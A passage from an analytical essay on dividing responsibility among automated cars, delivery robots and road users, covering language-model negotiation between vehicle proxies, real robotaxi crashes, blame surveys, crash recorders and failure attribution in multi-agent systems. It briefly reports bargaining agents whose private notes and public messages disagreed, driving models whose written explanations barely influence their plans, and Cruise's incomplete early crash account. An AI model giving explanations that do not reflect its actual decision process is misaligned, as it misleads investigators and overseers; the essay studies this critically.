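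Prescribed manoeuvres are a clearer case of duties changing. A vehicle needs special permission from a public authority to prescribe them, such as for police work, rescues or winter road maintenance. The car and the robot have no such permission and cannot give it to each other.

### Negotiating in ordinary language

Proxies could also negotiate in natural language. In *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that this would let vehicles from different makers explain their intentions to one another and to people, and would use little bandwidth.

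In *CoLMDriver*, a system built by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), cars whose planned paths may conflict form a group and take turns sending messages of up to 18 words. A message can include the car's planned actions and requests to the others, but not exact speeds. A language model on one of the cars then converts the conversation into an instruction for each car to stop, slow down, keep its speed or go faster. It also scores the group's consensus from 0 to 100, while formulas score safety and efficiency from the planned paths. The cars receive feedback on any low scores before the next round.

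Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CoLMIN*, have the cars consider several plans in each round instead of one. Each plan receives a total score:

score = 0.5 × safety + 0.2 × efficiency + 0.3 × consensus

The cars negotiate until a plan reaches an overall score of 0.85 or three rounds have passed. If no plan has reached 0.85 by then, they use the best one so far. A plan with a safety score of only 0.7 would pass if it had full marks for efficiency and consensus. Agreement among the cars should not offset danger to a cyclist who is not in the group.

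The vague wording would also make it hard to prove that an agreement was broken. According to *AutoMCM* (2021), ETSI's manoeuvre messages contain planned trajectories, which give a vehicle's positions over time. An investigator could therefore compare the robot's promised path with its actual one. "I will slow down" is easier for a passenger to understand but doesn't specify by how much. The log would also have to show whether the cars accepted a plan or used it only because negotiation had run out of time.

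Both teams tested their systems in CARLA, a driving simulator, with and without extra traffic that included pedestrians and cyclists. CoLMDriver completed 80% of its tasks without a penalty when there was no extra traffic and 63% when there was. CoLMIN's success rate fell from 81% to 67%. The table shows the results at intersections, and a safety score of 1 is perfect. It includes TCP, in which each car drives without negotiating, and a system based on fixed traffic rules.

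| System | Safety score without extra traffic | Safety score with extra traffic | Success rate with extra traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 0.94 | 0.91 | 44% |
| Fixed rules | 0.81 | 0.72 | 50% |
| CoLMDriver | 0.86 | 0.70 | 44% |
| CoLMIN | 0.94 | 0.70 | 53% |

*Intersection results from Liu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues.*

With extra traffic, the cars that did not negotiate had the best safety score. This does not prove that negotiation endangered cyclists, because the extra traffic also included vehicles and the score does not show whom the cars hit. Liu and colleagues also say that the extra traffic sometimes prevented the conflicts between test cars that the scenarios were meant to create. Still, negotiating at intersections had a much smaller advantage when some road users were not part of the negotiation.

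In these tests, every negotiating car ran the same system, designed to improve the group's overall performance, but Jansen's proxies would represent people and companies with different interests. If the car's maker also ran the software used to determine whether the proxies had reached consensus, the delivery company would have good reason to want an independent check.

There is little evidence from outside simulation. ETSI reports that several national and European research projects tested coordination messages, but these were formats for planned manoeuvres, not open-ended conversations. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 400 publications and found that researchers still evaluate cooperative driving mostly in simulation, on selected benchmarks or offline. It also says that coordination based on large AI models lacks verifiable real-time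 safety guarantees in open traffic.

A robotaxi and a delivery robot reportedly collided in Los Angeles in December 2024. It is unclear whether they exchanged any messages. Unless they had agreed which would go first, they failed to avoid each other but did not break an agreement.

### Bargaining power and assigned character

The passenger told her proxy to be assertive, which may have affected the agreement as well as the driving. Two related studies examine how an agent's assigned character affects bargaining over road space. In *Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), one language-model agent bargained for all the automated vehicles on a road and another for all the human-driven ones. Both agents used Gemma 3 12B.

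In each round, an agent chose a private target and a public claim for its side's share of the road. The agents had a deal once their public claims added up to no more than the whole road. They had five rounds, and each round of delay reduced the value of a deal by 10%. If they failed to agree, each side received a share in proportion to its traffic, valued as if they had settled in the last round. The researchers ran three trials of each combination of 45 traffic mixes, four pairings of aggressive and fair agents, and two levels of traffic knowledge, for a total of 1,080 trials.

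| Agent for automated vehicles | Agent for human-driven vehicles | Trials that ended in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Aggressive | 31.9% |
| Aggressive | Fair | 54.8% |
| Fair | Aggressive | 83.7% |
| Fair | Fair | 99.3% |

*Results when both agents had traffic knowledge, from Zhou and colleagues.*

The agents' assigned character clearly mattered, but the difference between the two middle rows is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the effect of fairness depends on which side shows it. However, the instructions also differed. The aggressive agent in the second row was told to seek road space even if this harmed the other side, while the one in the third row was told to seek it even if this reduced the other side's share. The harsher wording in the second row may explain some of the difference.

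Without traffic knowledge, agreement in the second row rose to 70.4%. With it, the agent for human-driven vehicles cited their slower reactions and larger safety gaps to justify claiming more road, even though it was told to be fair.

When both agents were aggressive, they agreed in only 6.7% of trials with equal traffic, compared with 35% when one side had more. Automated vehicles tended to get more than their proportional share when they were in the minority and less when they were in the majority. The rules of the game alone could produce this pattern. If one side has 80% of the traffic, failing to agree is worth 0.8 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.52, to that side and 0.13 to the other. An immediate agreement is worth 1 in total, which is about 0.34 more than both sides get without one. If they split that gain evenly, the majority gets 70% of the road and the minority 30%. Bargaining power depends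 on what each side gets without an agreement, which at the crossing would depend on who had priority.

*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026) examined how the agents talked. It had the same authors, model and trial design as the previous study, so it is not independent confirmation. Of its 1,080 trials, 69.4% ended in agreement. An agent answered pressure or a dismissal by raising its claim in every failed negotiation, but in only 2.7% of successful ones. An agent's private notes and public messages expressed the same attitude in only 44.5% of turns, although its private and public claims were often identical. A proxy would therefore do better to rely on the terms of an offer than on its friendly tone.

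Zhou and colleagues warn that both studies model populations of vehicles, not individual cars. No human drivers took part either, and a language model represented all of them. The results still make it plausible that a principal's settings affect which agreements a proxy can reach. If so, the passenger could not treat the deal with the robot as unrelated to her instructions.

### If the robot breaks the agreement

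Suppose the robot agrees to wait, then drives out to save time. The car takes half a second to react and can brake at up to 7 m/s². As before, the van is 12 m behind the car and travelling at 10 m/s when the car starts braking, and the van's driver brakes 1.2 seconds later. The outcome depends on how far the car is from the robot's path when it learns that the robot is coming.

| Car's distance from the robot's path | Braking needed | Result |
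|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 2.9 m/s² | The van stops 3.9 m behind the car |
| 12 m | 4.0 m/s² | The van stops 0.9 m behind the car |
| 10 m | 5.3 m/s² | The van hits the car at 4 m/s |
| 8 m | 8.0 m/s² | The car cannot stop in time and hits the robot |

The robot would have been wrong to drive in front of the car even without an agreement. But the agreement gave the car a reason not to slow earlier, and makes it difficult for the delivery company to claim that the car's approach was unexpected. It therefore seems fair for the delivery company to bear more of the two companies' shared loss than it would have without the agreement. Dividing that loss should not delay payment to the van driver.

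The robot might also have a good reason to move, such as getting out of the way of an ambulance. A duty to wait whatever happened would be dangerous, so it makes more sense to require the robot to keep the agreement when it safely can and otherwise cancel as early as possible. At 15 m the car is nearly two seconds away, which gives everyone enough warning to stop comfortably, but at 10 m even an honest cancellation comes too late for the van.

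The car's company should still be responsible for relying too heavily on the robot's promise. If the car could have kept enough room to stop gently with a second's delay, the promise is a poor excuse for not doing so.

### If the car breaks the agreement

In the original scene, the agreement was that the car would go first, but the car had already broken it by stopping for the cyclist. Nobody would want the car to have gone first and hit her, so any duty to follow an agreement has to give way to the safety constraint.

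The car's company has a weaker excuse if the car stops suddenly because its passenger has decided to get out. The robot loses only a little time, but the van may crash. The van driver would complain that the car stopped dangerously without a good reason, and that complaint would be just as serious if the car had never communicated with the robot.

The robot and the car could collide if the robot takes the car's stop as permission to cross and the car then moves off, relying on the robot's earlier promise to wait. Position broadcasts can't serve as acknowledgements, because they don't show whether a stopped car has paused or given up its turn. The robot should wait for an explicit cancellation, and the car should check the crossing again before moving off. If neither does, both companies have contributed to the collision, and it would be unfair to decide between them only by asking who first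 departed from the plan.

### If both keep it and the cyclist suffers

Now suppose the car is 24 m from the cyclist's path and she needs 3.5 seconds to get across. Without an agreement, the car would slow steadily from 8 to 4 m/s for the robot and arrive after four seconds, half a second after she had crossed. Because the robot has agreed to wait, the car keeps its speed and arrives after three seconds. She brakes hard to avoid it and falls.

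Both proxies kept the agreement, but it saved the passenger a second and removed the gap that the cyclist needed. If the cyclist had priority, the car should have let her cross, and the robot's agreement is no defence because the robot could not waive her right of way. The agreement may help explain why the car failed to yield, but it does not reduce what the car's company owes her.

If the car had priority, the cyclist's claim is weaker. She had no right to the extra second that the robot would otherwise have created, although the car still had to slow down if it could detect that she was crossing. Whether or not the car had priority, it is hard to blame the robot's company for a single wait. The company would be easier to blame if it had records of such agreements regularly leaving cyclists without enough time to cross, because it could then foresee the danger and change how its robots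 negotiated.

The view that an agreement between proxies leaves road duties the same is strongest for people outside the agreement, because otherwise two companies could reduce their obligations to a cyclist by exchanging messages she never saw.

### If a message arrives late

Suppose the robot cancels when the car is 12 m away, but the car receives the message a quarter of a second later. By then it is only 10 m away, and the van hits it. The robot's company can say that its robot gave notice in time, while the car's company can say that its car responded as soon as it received the message.

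Radio transmission usually takes less time than this. Gao and colleagues list typical delays of 1 to 100 milliseconds, depending on the technology, and at 8 m/s the car covers only 0.8 m in 100 milliseconds. But Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues found that the rules for managing a crowded radio channel can significantly affect coordination. Negotiating in language is much slower. CoLMIN's negotiations took 9.5 seconds on average, during which the car would cover 76 m.

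An acceptance could reasonably count only once its sender receives confirmation. Until then, each proxy should drive as though there were no agreement. If the robot has agreed to stay put and then cancels, it should keep still until the car confirms the cancellation, unless staying put would be more dangerous. The robot's company would be at fault if its robot set off without that confirmation, and the car's company would be at fault if its car confirmed the cancellation but carried on anyway.

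But the confirmation can also get lost, and sending more confirmations leaves the same uncertainty about the last one. The car therefore needs enough room to stop even if the robot's final message never arrives.

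## How much should fall on the human road user

At the crossing, the car's proxy predicted that the cyclist would yield, but she sped up. Someone who blames her for the crash could mean any of three things:

- she broke a rule, for example by riding across when the car had priority;
- she did something that the car failed to predict;
- she reacted to the car, perhaps by hurrying out of its way.

Each claim needs different evidence, and more than one can be true. In *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, Metzger (2026) reports a crash much like the invented one. According to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, its car was yielding to a pedestrian when a human driver ran into it from behind. Police cited the driver for following too closely. The driver may well have been reacting to the car's stop, but that does not excuse following too closely beforehand.

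### How a car guesses what someone will do

A proxy cannot observe a road user's intentions, so it tracks her position, speed, acceleration and direction, estimates how likely she is to do various things next, and plans around those estimates.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of cyclists who approach this crossing yield to a car. The cyclist stops pedalling, as do 60% of those who yield and 20% of those who don't. The probability that she will yield is then

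(0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.875

The car can be fairly confident, but it will still be wrong about one such cyclist in eight.

Whether cyclists yield also depends on how the car moves. Suppose the 70% comes from recordings in which two-thirds of the cars kept their speed and one-third slowed down. Suppose also that 90% of cyclists yielded to the cars that kept their speed, but only 30% yielded to those that slowed, because the rest thought the driver was letting them go. If a car slows down and still predicts that 70% of cyclists will yield, the prediction will often be wrong, partly because the car slowed. If a car never slows, nearly all cyclists will yield to it.

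A better predictor would estimate separately what the cyclist will do if the car slows and if it does not. The cyclist also has to predict what the car will do. With a human driver she could use eye contact or a wave, but with an automated car she may have only its speed and position to judge by, and most of her experience is with human-driven cars.

### Whether a wrong prediction counts against the cyclist

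There is a reasonable case for holding the cyclist responsible for being unpredictable. Traffic depends on people relying on one another, and a car that had to allow for everything a cyclist might do would hardly move. But the company chose the prediction software and decided how much the car's driving should depend on it, and the cyclist cannot know how each company's software predicts she will behave.

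The second argument is stronger, because doing something a car failed to predict is not wrong in itself. If the car had priority, the cyclist was wrong not to give way, and she would have been just as wrong if the car had predicted it. If she had priority, the car's plan depended on her giving up her right of way. The failed prediction does not add to her blame in either case. A misleading signal might add to it if she knew that others would rely on it, but a cyclist who stops pedalling has not promised to stop.

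Not every wrong prediction is the company's fault. Even a perfectly calibrated prediction made with 87.5% confidence is wrong one time in eight, so an investigator should also ask how the car acted on the prediction. From 8 m/s, the car needs 10.7 m to stop gently (at 3 m/s²) and 4.6 m to stop hard (at 7 m/s²). Ignoring any delay in braking, it could have kept its speed until it was 10.7 m from her path and still stopped gently. Because of the prediction, it kept its speed for another 6 m, or about three-quarters of a second.

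If the cyclist began to speed up before the car reached the 10.7 m point, the car should have responded. If she sped up later, the car could have stopped gently only by slowing before she did anything unusual. Whether it should have slowed that early depends on how bad a hard stop would be. With a van close behind, a one-in-eight chance of having to brake hard seems too high.

### A bus that did not give way

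On 14 February 2016, a Google self-driving car hit the side of a public bus in Mountain View, California. CBS News' *Video shows Google self-driving car hit a bus* reports that the car had moved to the right side of a wide lane to turn, then stopped because of sandbags around a storm drain. To get past them, it had to move left into the part of the lane used by traffic going straight. It let several cars pass and then edged out in front of the bus, which was travelling at about 15 mph. Nobody was hurt.

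Google explained that its software had predicted that the bus would let the car in, and that the employee in the driver's seat had expected the same. The bus driver presumably expected the car to stay where it was. Google accepted some responsibility because "if our car hadn't moved there wouldn't have been a collision". The car's movement was a cause in that sense, but so was the bus's. The transit agency concluded from the video that its driver was not responsible, while an independent claims adjuster had yet to decide who was liable.

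The employee agreed with the software, which is some evidence that the prediction was a natural one. But a natural expectation may still be unsafe to act on, particularly an expectation that somebody else will make room. It remained an open question whether the bus driver should have slowed for a car that was already edging out.

### A pedestrian thrown into a robotaxi's path

On 2 October 2023, a woman in San Francisco crossed a street against the pedestrian signal. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Nissan's driver fled. Koopman (2024) reconstructs the events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent.

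| Seconds before the robotaxi hit her | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| 5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| 2.9 | The Nissan hits her in the next lane | 17.6 mph |
| 0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| 0.25 | The robotaxi sends braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |

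*Adapted from Koopman.*

The robotaxi accelerated while the woman was in its lane because it predicted, correctly, that she would be gone before it arrived. Koopman thinks this may have broken a California rule that drivers must slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The robotaxi's forecasts for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but its software did not account for that possibility.

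Cruise wrote that its robotaxi "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian, and Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's conclusion that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. But Koopman cites Exponent's finding that the robotaxi would have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Both of Exponent's findings could be true, because a car can have time to stop for someone even if it could not predict that she would land in front of it.

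Few human drivers could have reacted that quickly. Koopman complains that Exponent's account sometimes compares the robotaxi with a very capable machine and sometimes with a reasonable human driver. How much responsibility for the robotaxi's first impact falls on Cruise and how much on the Nissan's driver therefore remains unclear. The woman broke a rule by crossing when she did, but the Nissan threw her into the other lane, so that movement was neither her choice nor her reaction.

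Responsibility for what followed is easier to assign. The robotaxi stopped, misclassified the collision as a side impact, and pulled over with the pedestrian underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Exponent conceded that an alert human driver would have known about the impact and not driven on without investigating. The Nissan's driver created the emergency, but that does not excuse the decision to move again. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that the robotaxi should have waited for remote confirmation before moving.

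A similar sequence may have happened in Dallas in August 2026. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that, according to police, a man died after a car struck him and caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane.

### A child outside a school

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board has published preliminary findings. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a junction and hurried across the road, passing between that car and the one ahead. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph when it braked, and she reported minor injuries. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

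Waymo states in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. It estimates, using its own model, that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph, with more than five times the energy.

If the model is right, this is good evidence that the car braked quickly, but it does not show that 17 mph was a sensible speed outside a school at drop-off time. Braking that slows a car from 17 to 6 mph would stop a car travelling at about 16 mph (√(17² − 6²)) in the same distance. A car going 15 mph that braked equally hard from the same place would therefore have stopped before reaching her.

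The local speed limit therefore matters. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably exceeding a 15 mph school limit. But Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* places the crash about 40 feet north of a zone boundary, so it is unclear whether that limit applied. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and NHTSA opened its own investigation.

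The girl's crossing may have been careless, but a nine-year-old has less foresight than an adult and should not be blamed as much. It is easy to predict that some child will run out from between two cars outside a school. A company should answer for failing to allow for that sort of behaviour, even when no software could have predicted the particular child.

### Whom people blame

Juries and newspaper readers may not draw these distinctions. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked Americans recruited online about invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In most versions the car had two drivers, a main driver and a backup who was supposed to correct mistakes, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants used 100-point scales to rate how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers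 combined the two ratings.

In the first study, with 786 participants, the backup driver sometimes wrongly took over from a main driver who was doing well. In those cases, the backup scored between 81 and 87 and the main driver between 16 and 22, and which of them was human made no significant difference. The results changed when both drivers failed to avoid the pedestrian.

| Main driver | Backup driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of backup driver |
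|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Human | Machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine | Human | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Machine | Machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

*Average ratings when both drivers erred, from Awad and colleagues.*

In cars that a person and a machine shared, people rated the human as more responsible than the machine, by about 20 points on average in this study and 17 points in a second study with 779 participants. They did not think the machine was less competent. In a third study, with 973 participants, the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. The average difference was only about 4 points, and whether a driver was human or a machine had no significant effect. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes the published version of the research, which had nearly 5,000 respondents, and reports the same bias against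 human drivers when both the human and the machine made mistakes.

The table shows that the difference comes mostly from leniency towards the machine. A human who shared the car with a machine received about the same rating as one who shared it with another human, but a machine's rating fell by 10 to 15 points when its partner was human.

*Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) examined how people assign responsibility to vehicle occupants who are not driving. Seven experiments with 2,668 participants compared the owner of a fully automated car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi, after crashes that injured a pedestrian in the same way. Participants held the occupants of the driverless vehicles more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger. They expected those occupants to foresee more of what might happen, but did not think they had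 more control.

Other results concern vehicles and people that made no mistake. In the first study by Awad and colleagues, a machine that drove correctly until a human wrongly took over scored only 16, slightly less than the 19 for a human in the same position. This gives no sign that people are harsher towards blameless machines. Yet in their second study, when a fully automated car failed to swerve, the person inside scored 33, though she did none of the driving. When the driver of an ordinary car made the same mistake, the car and its maker scored 36.

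Earlier research suggested that people may blame robots more than humans for the same decision, so Awad and colleagues had some reason to expect people to be harsher on machines. Their findings conflict less with those of Zhai and colleagues than they seem to, because the experiments compare different things. Awad and colleagues mostly compared a person with a machine when both were driving. Zhai and colleagues compared two kinds of passenger, and only the ordinary taxi had a human driver to blame. People may look for a human to hold responsible and choose a passenger if there is no driver. That would fit both results, but neither study tested it directly, and Zhai and colleagues attribute their result to foresight.

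Participants in these experiments never judged a cyclist or the driver of another vehicle. A jury might blame the car at the crossing less because the van driver also made a mistake, but that is a guess based on cases in which the human and the machine shared one vehicle.

The experiments also show only how people assign blame, not whether they are right. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers and suggest that national safety rules may be needed to correct this. Their worry is reasonable, but they assume that a person and a machine that make the same mistake deserve the same blame, and a survey cannot establish that.

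### The moral crumple zone

Such judgements can go wrong by creating what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails despite having had little control over it. This person protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Ryan and colleagues describe a similar idea, the "liability sink". The distracted safety driver in the Tempe crash is an obvious candidate.

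The experiments support this idea only in part. Leniency towards machines protects manufacturers, but Awad and colleagues did not find that people blamed the human much more when that human worked with a machine. The passengers in Zhai and colleagues' study fit the idea better, because they were given extra responsibility for a car they could not steer.

Elish was writing mainly about operators, so extending her idea to other road users takes some care. A person is not a crumple zone merely because she is blamed. The Nissan's driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled, and deserved blame whatever the robotaxi did. But blame that a driver deserves can still draw attention away from a machine's separate failure. Cruise's managers concentrated on correcting reports that their vehicle had caused the accident, and the company's early account left out that the robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian.

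The same could happen to the van driver at the crossing, although the driver did follow too closely. The cyclist would be a clearer example of a crumple zone if she had priority and the company said only that she had behaved unpredictably.

### Who should adapt to whom

Some of these crashes happen because people and automated cars drive differently. Automated cars tend to follow rules strictly and brake early, while people often speed, follow closely and expect others to bend the rules too. Engineers have therefore suggested making automated cars drive more like people, even if that means breaking some rules.

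Some philosophers object that making automated cars drive more like humans would copy bad habits such as speeding, which is dangerous however common it is. They think it would be better to make human drivers behave more like automated cars, for example with speed limiters, alcohol locks and collision warnings. They also argue that if automated cars turn out to be much safer, people who keep driving themselves will have a duty to switch or take extra precautions.

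One objection is that speed limiters restrict drivers' freedom. The philosophers reply that drivers have no legal or moral freedom to speed, so a limiter would take away only the physical ability to do so. Another objection is that human dignity includes choosing to obey the law instead of having a machine enforce it. They reply that safety matters more on the roads, and that drivers would still have plenty of rules to apply for themselves.

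Both replies are fairly convincing for the van driver, who controls a heavy vehicle that can kill people. A collision warning that cut the driver's reaction time from 1.2 to 0.9 seconds would have let the van stop about half a metre short of the car. If the speed limit were 30 km/h, a limiter would also have prevented the crash, other things being equal.

The argument is much weaker for cyclists and pedestrians. They put others at far less risk and may have no safer way to travel, and the children among them cannot reasonably be expected to learn how a car's software works. The same philosophers accept that it would be unfair to give people duties that most of them could not carry out. Most cyclists and pedestrians could not carry out a duty to move in the ways an unknown model predicts.

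If people had to adapt to whatever automated cars required of them, a company would also have an incentive to sell cars that required more, since this could reduce its responsibility. It would be fairer to require people to change their behavior only when they can learn what is required and do it without much difficulty, and when a public authority has decided that the change is worth making. A cyclist could then be at fault for ignoring a new priority rule at the crossing, but not for failing to behave like the cyclists in a company's recordings.

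## Whether an attribution can be checked

The car's company might say that the cyclist at the crossing sped up too late for the car to stop gently. The car's last chance to stop gently came only about three-quarters of a second before its last chance to stop at all, so the claim depends on exactly when she sped up. If she disputes it, she has only her memory to set against the company's logs.

### What an investigator would need

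An outside investigator would need records from both proxies, and a way to rerun their decisions, to test the company's claim and work out what else contributed to the crash.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Synchronised clocks | Whether the cyclist sped up before or after the car's last chance to stop gently |
| Sensor data | What each machine could detect of the cyclist and the van |
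| Predictions | How probable the car's software considered it that she would yield |
| Messages | What the robot offered, what the car accepted, and when |
| Delegation policy in force | Whether the passenger chose to be assertive or the proxy learned it from her reactions |
| Software version | Which planner made the decision, in case an update has since replaced it |
| A way to rerun each planner | Whether the car would have slowed under another policy, prediction or agreement |

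Rerunning the planners is probably the hardest part. Some planners use random numbers, so a company that kept the inputs but not those numbers might get a different decision the second time. The investigator would also need the robot's planner, which belongs to another company.

### What recorders must keep

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping, requires a recorder that logs the software version and when the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, begins or ends an emergency manoeuvre, or detects a collision. These records help settle whether a person or the system was driving. But the recorded times only have to be accurate to within a second, which is too coarse for the dispute about the cyclist. The regulation also limits these systems to roads that exclude cyclists and pedestrians.

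Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires more. After an accident or near miss, the keeper must have a record of the car's position, speed, acceleration and software status, the safety systems that operated, and any commands or information it received from outside. The record might therefore include the robot's messages, but not necessarily the car's replies.

The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted a broader international rule on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but it is not yet binding. The draft, numbered 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months (United Nations, 2026). The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, so that period runs until at least late January 2027.

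UN News (2026) reports that vehicles under the new rule must record safety-relevant data and keep it available for oversight. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, describes a proposed amendment that would require images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. At the crossing, the van hit the car about 1.8 seconds after the car began to brake, so images triggered by the collision would start about 5.2 seconds before the braking. The proxies made their agreement and the car predicted that the cyclist would yield within that period, but the images would show neither.

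The table applies these records to Jansen's four sources of a proxy's behaviour.

| Source | Regulation 157 recorder | German autonomous driving law | Images under the proposed amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety constraint | When an emergency manoeuvre began and ended | Which safety system operated and what triggered it | The hazard the car braked for |
| Delegation policy | Nothing | Perhaps the setting, if the passenger sent it from her phone | Nothing |
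| Inferred behaviour | Nothing | Nothing | What the cyclist did, but not what the car expected |
| Negotiated compromise | Nothing | Perhaps the robot's messages | That the robot waited, but not why |

The new rule covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, judging by the categories that GlobalAutoRegs lists. A delivery robot on the pavement would probably fall outside it, in which case the rule would not require the robot's company to record its side of the agreement.

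Access to the records is also limited, and Regulation 157 leaves it to national law. In Germany, the keeper of an autonomous car must give the data to the federal vehicle authority on request. For cars with a driver ready to take over, the keeper must also give a much shorter record to anyone who needs it for a claim after an accident. The new UN rule requires records to be available for oversight, but this does not give the cyclist a right to see them. Without such a right, she may have to sue and hope that a court orders disclosure. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an expert group working on the recorders planned to submit guidance in July on what "readily accessible" means.

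### When the same records fit two stories

Even complete records would not always show what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that half of all cyclists at this crossing speed up when a car approaches briskly, and half also speed up when it approaches slowly. Two different models would explain this:

- Half the cyclists always speed up and the other half never do.
- Half speed up only for a brisk car, and the other half only for a slow one.

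In the crash, the car drove briskly and the cyclist sped up. Under the first model, she would also have sped up for a slow car, so the passenger's policy did not affect her. Under the second, she would have yielded to a slow car, so the policy made her speed up. More recordings could not show which model is right, because nobody can observe the same cyclist meeting a brisk car and a slow one at the same moment.

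The assumptions that Triantafyllou and colleagues use to calculate shares would exclude the second model. However, they point out that a model satisfying their main assumption can reproduce any pattern of observed behaviour. An investigator therefore cannot disprove that assumption from records alone and needs some other reason to accept it, such as knowledge of how cyclists react to cars.

Attributions to the proxies are easier to check, because an investigator can rerun the car's planner with a different policy. That isn't possible for the cyclist or the van driver, so an attribution will often be least certain about the people who had no proxy.

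### When an explanation is not the reason

If a car uses a language model and generates an explanation of why it braked, that explanation can be sensible and still have little to do with the model's decision.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested whether driving models that write out their reasoning before planning a path actually use that reasoning. Removing details of the car's own motion and its route made the plans much worse, but removing the written reasoning made little difference. The researchers suggest that the reasoning is mostly a by-product of training. They trained these models themselves, so other designs may depend more on what they write. But a company should have to demonstrate that before relying on its car's explanation in a dispute.

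One way to test a car's explanation of its behavior is to rerun its planner without the stated cause. If the explanation is that the car slowed for a pedestrian, but the planner slows it just as much with the pedestrian removed, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete. Asking passengers whether the explanation seems clear would not reveal this.

### Automatic attribution among software agents

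Researchers have not yet measured how well anyone can attribute a crash between negotiating proxies. The closest tests concern teams of language-model agents that fail at a shared task.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed attempts by 127 agent systems to answer questions that require steps such as searching the web. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The labelling took about 84 hours in total, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before the three discussed them.

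The researchers then asked language models to find the same agent and step. They tried giving a model the whole log at once, one step at a time, or in successively smaller halves. The best method for identifying agents was right 53.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for random guessing. The best method for identifying steps was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. In the one hand-built system, all three methods identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, even though they often misjudged individual failures. This supports investigating many similar crashes together.

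Results have since improved. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps how each step uses information from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their origins and forward to their effects. On the same 184 failures, it identified 72.3% of the agents and 52.7% of the steps.

The evaluation of DeFA also used 300 failures from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) explains that each of these failures was made by inserting an error into a successful attempt, and was kept only if the attempt then failed. This makes the correct answer much more certain, but the test is also easier. A language model that read the whole log found the faulty step in 69.7% of these cases, compared with 17.9% on the original benchmark. DeFA's score of 80.3% on the newer benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle failures that arise naturally.

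*CockpitHAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to driving. It collects 212 failures of in-car assistants, with records of the conversation and of the vehicle's state and surroundings. Wang, Liu and colleagues mention an assistant that correctly understood a command to turn the lights off and, by doing so, dangerously reduced visibility. An investigator who read only the conversation would find nothing wrong. Their system identified 78.3% of the responsible agents but only 38.2% of the steps. It also gives extra weight to a safety analyst's opinion when the danger is severe, which makes sense for engineers looking for hazards but would be hard to defend when dividing costs between parties.

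Scores for the same system also differ between research groups. Wang and colleagues report that their system identified 77.9% and 86.5% of the agents in the two parts of Who&When. When Deng and colleagues ran it with other language models, it identified at most 63.6% across both parts.

More complete records help considerably. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures with each agent's instructions and inputs as well as its outputs. They judged that developers could not reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone in at least 21% of the original Who&When cases.

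| What the automated investigator had | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full records | 66% | 30% |
| Full records and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

*From Chen and colleagues.*

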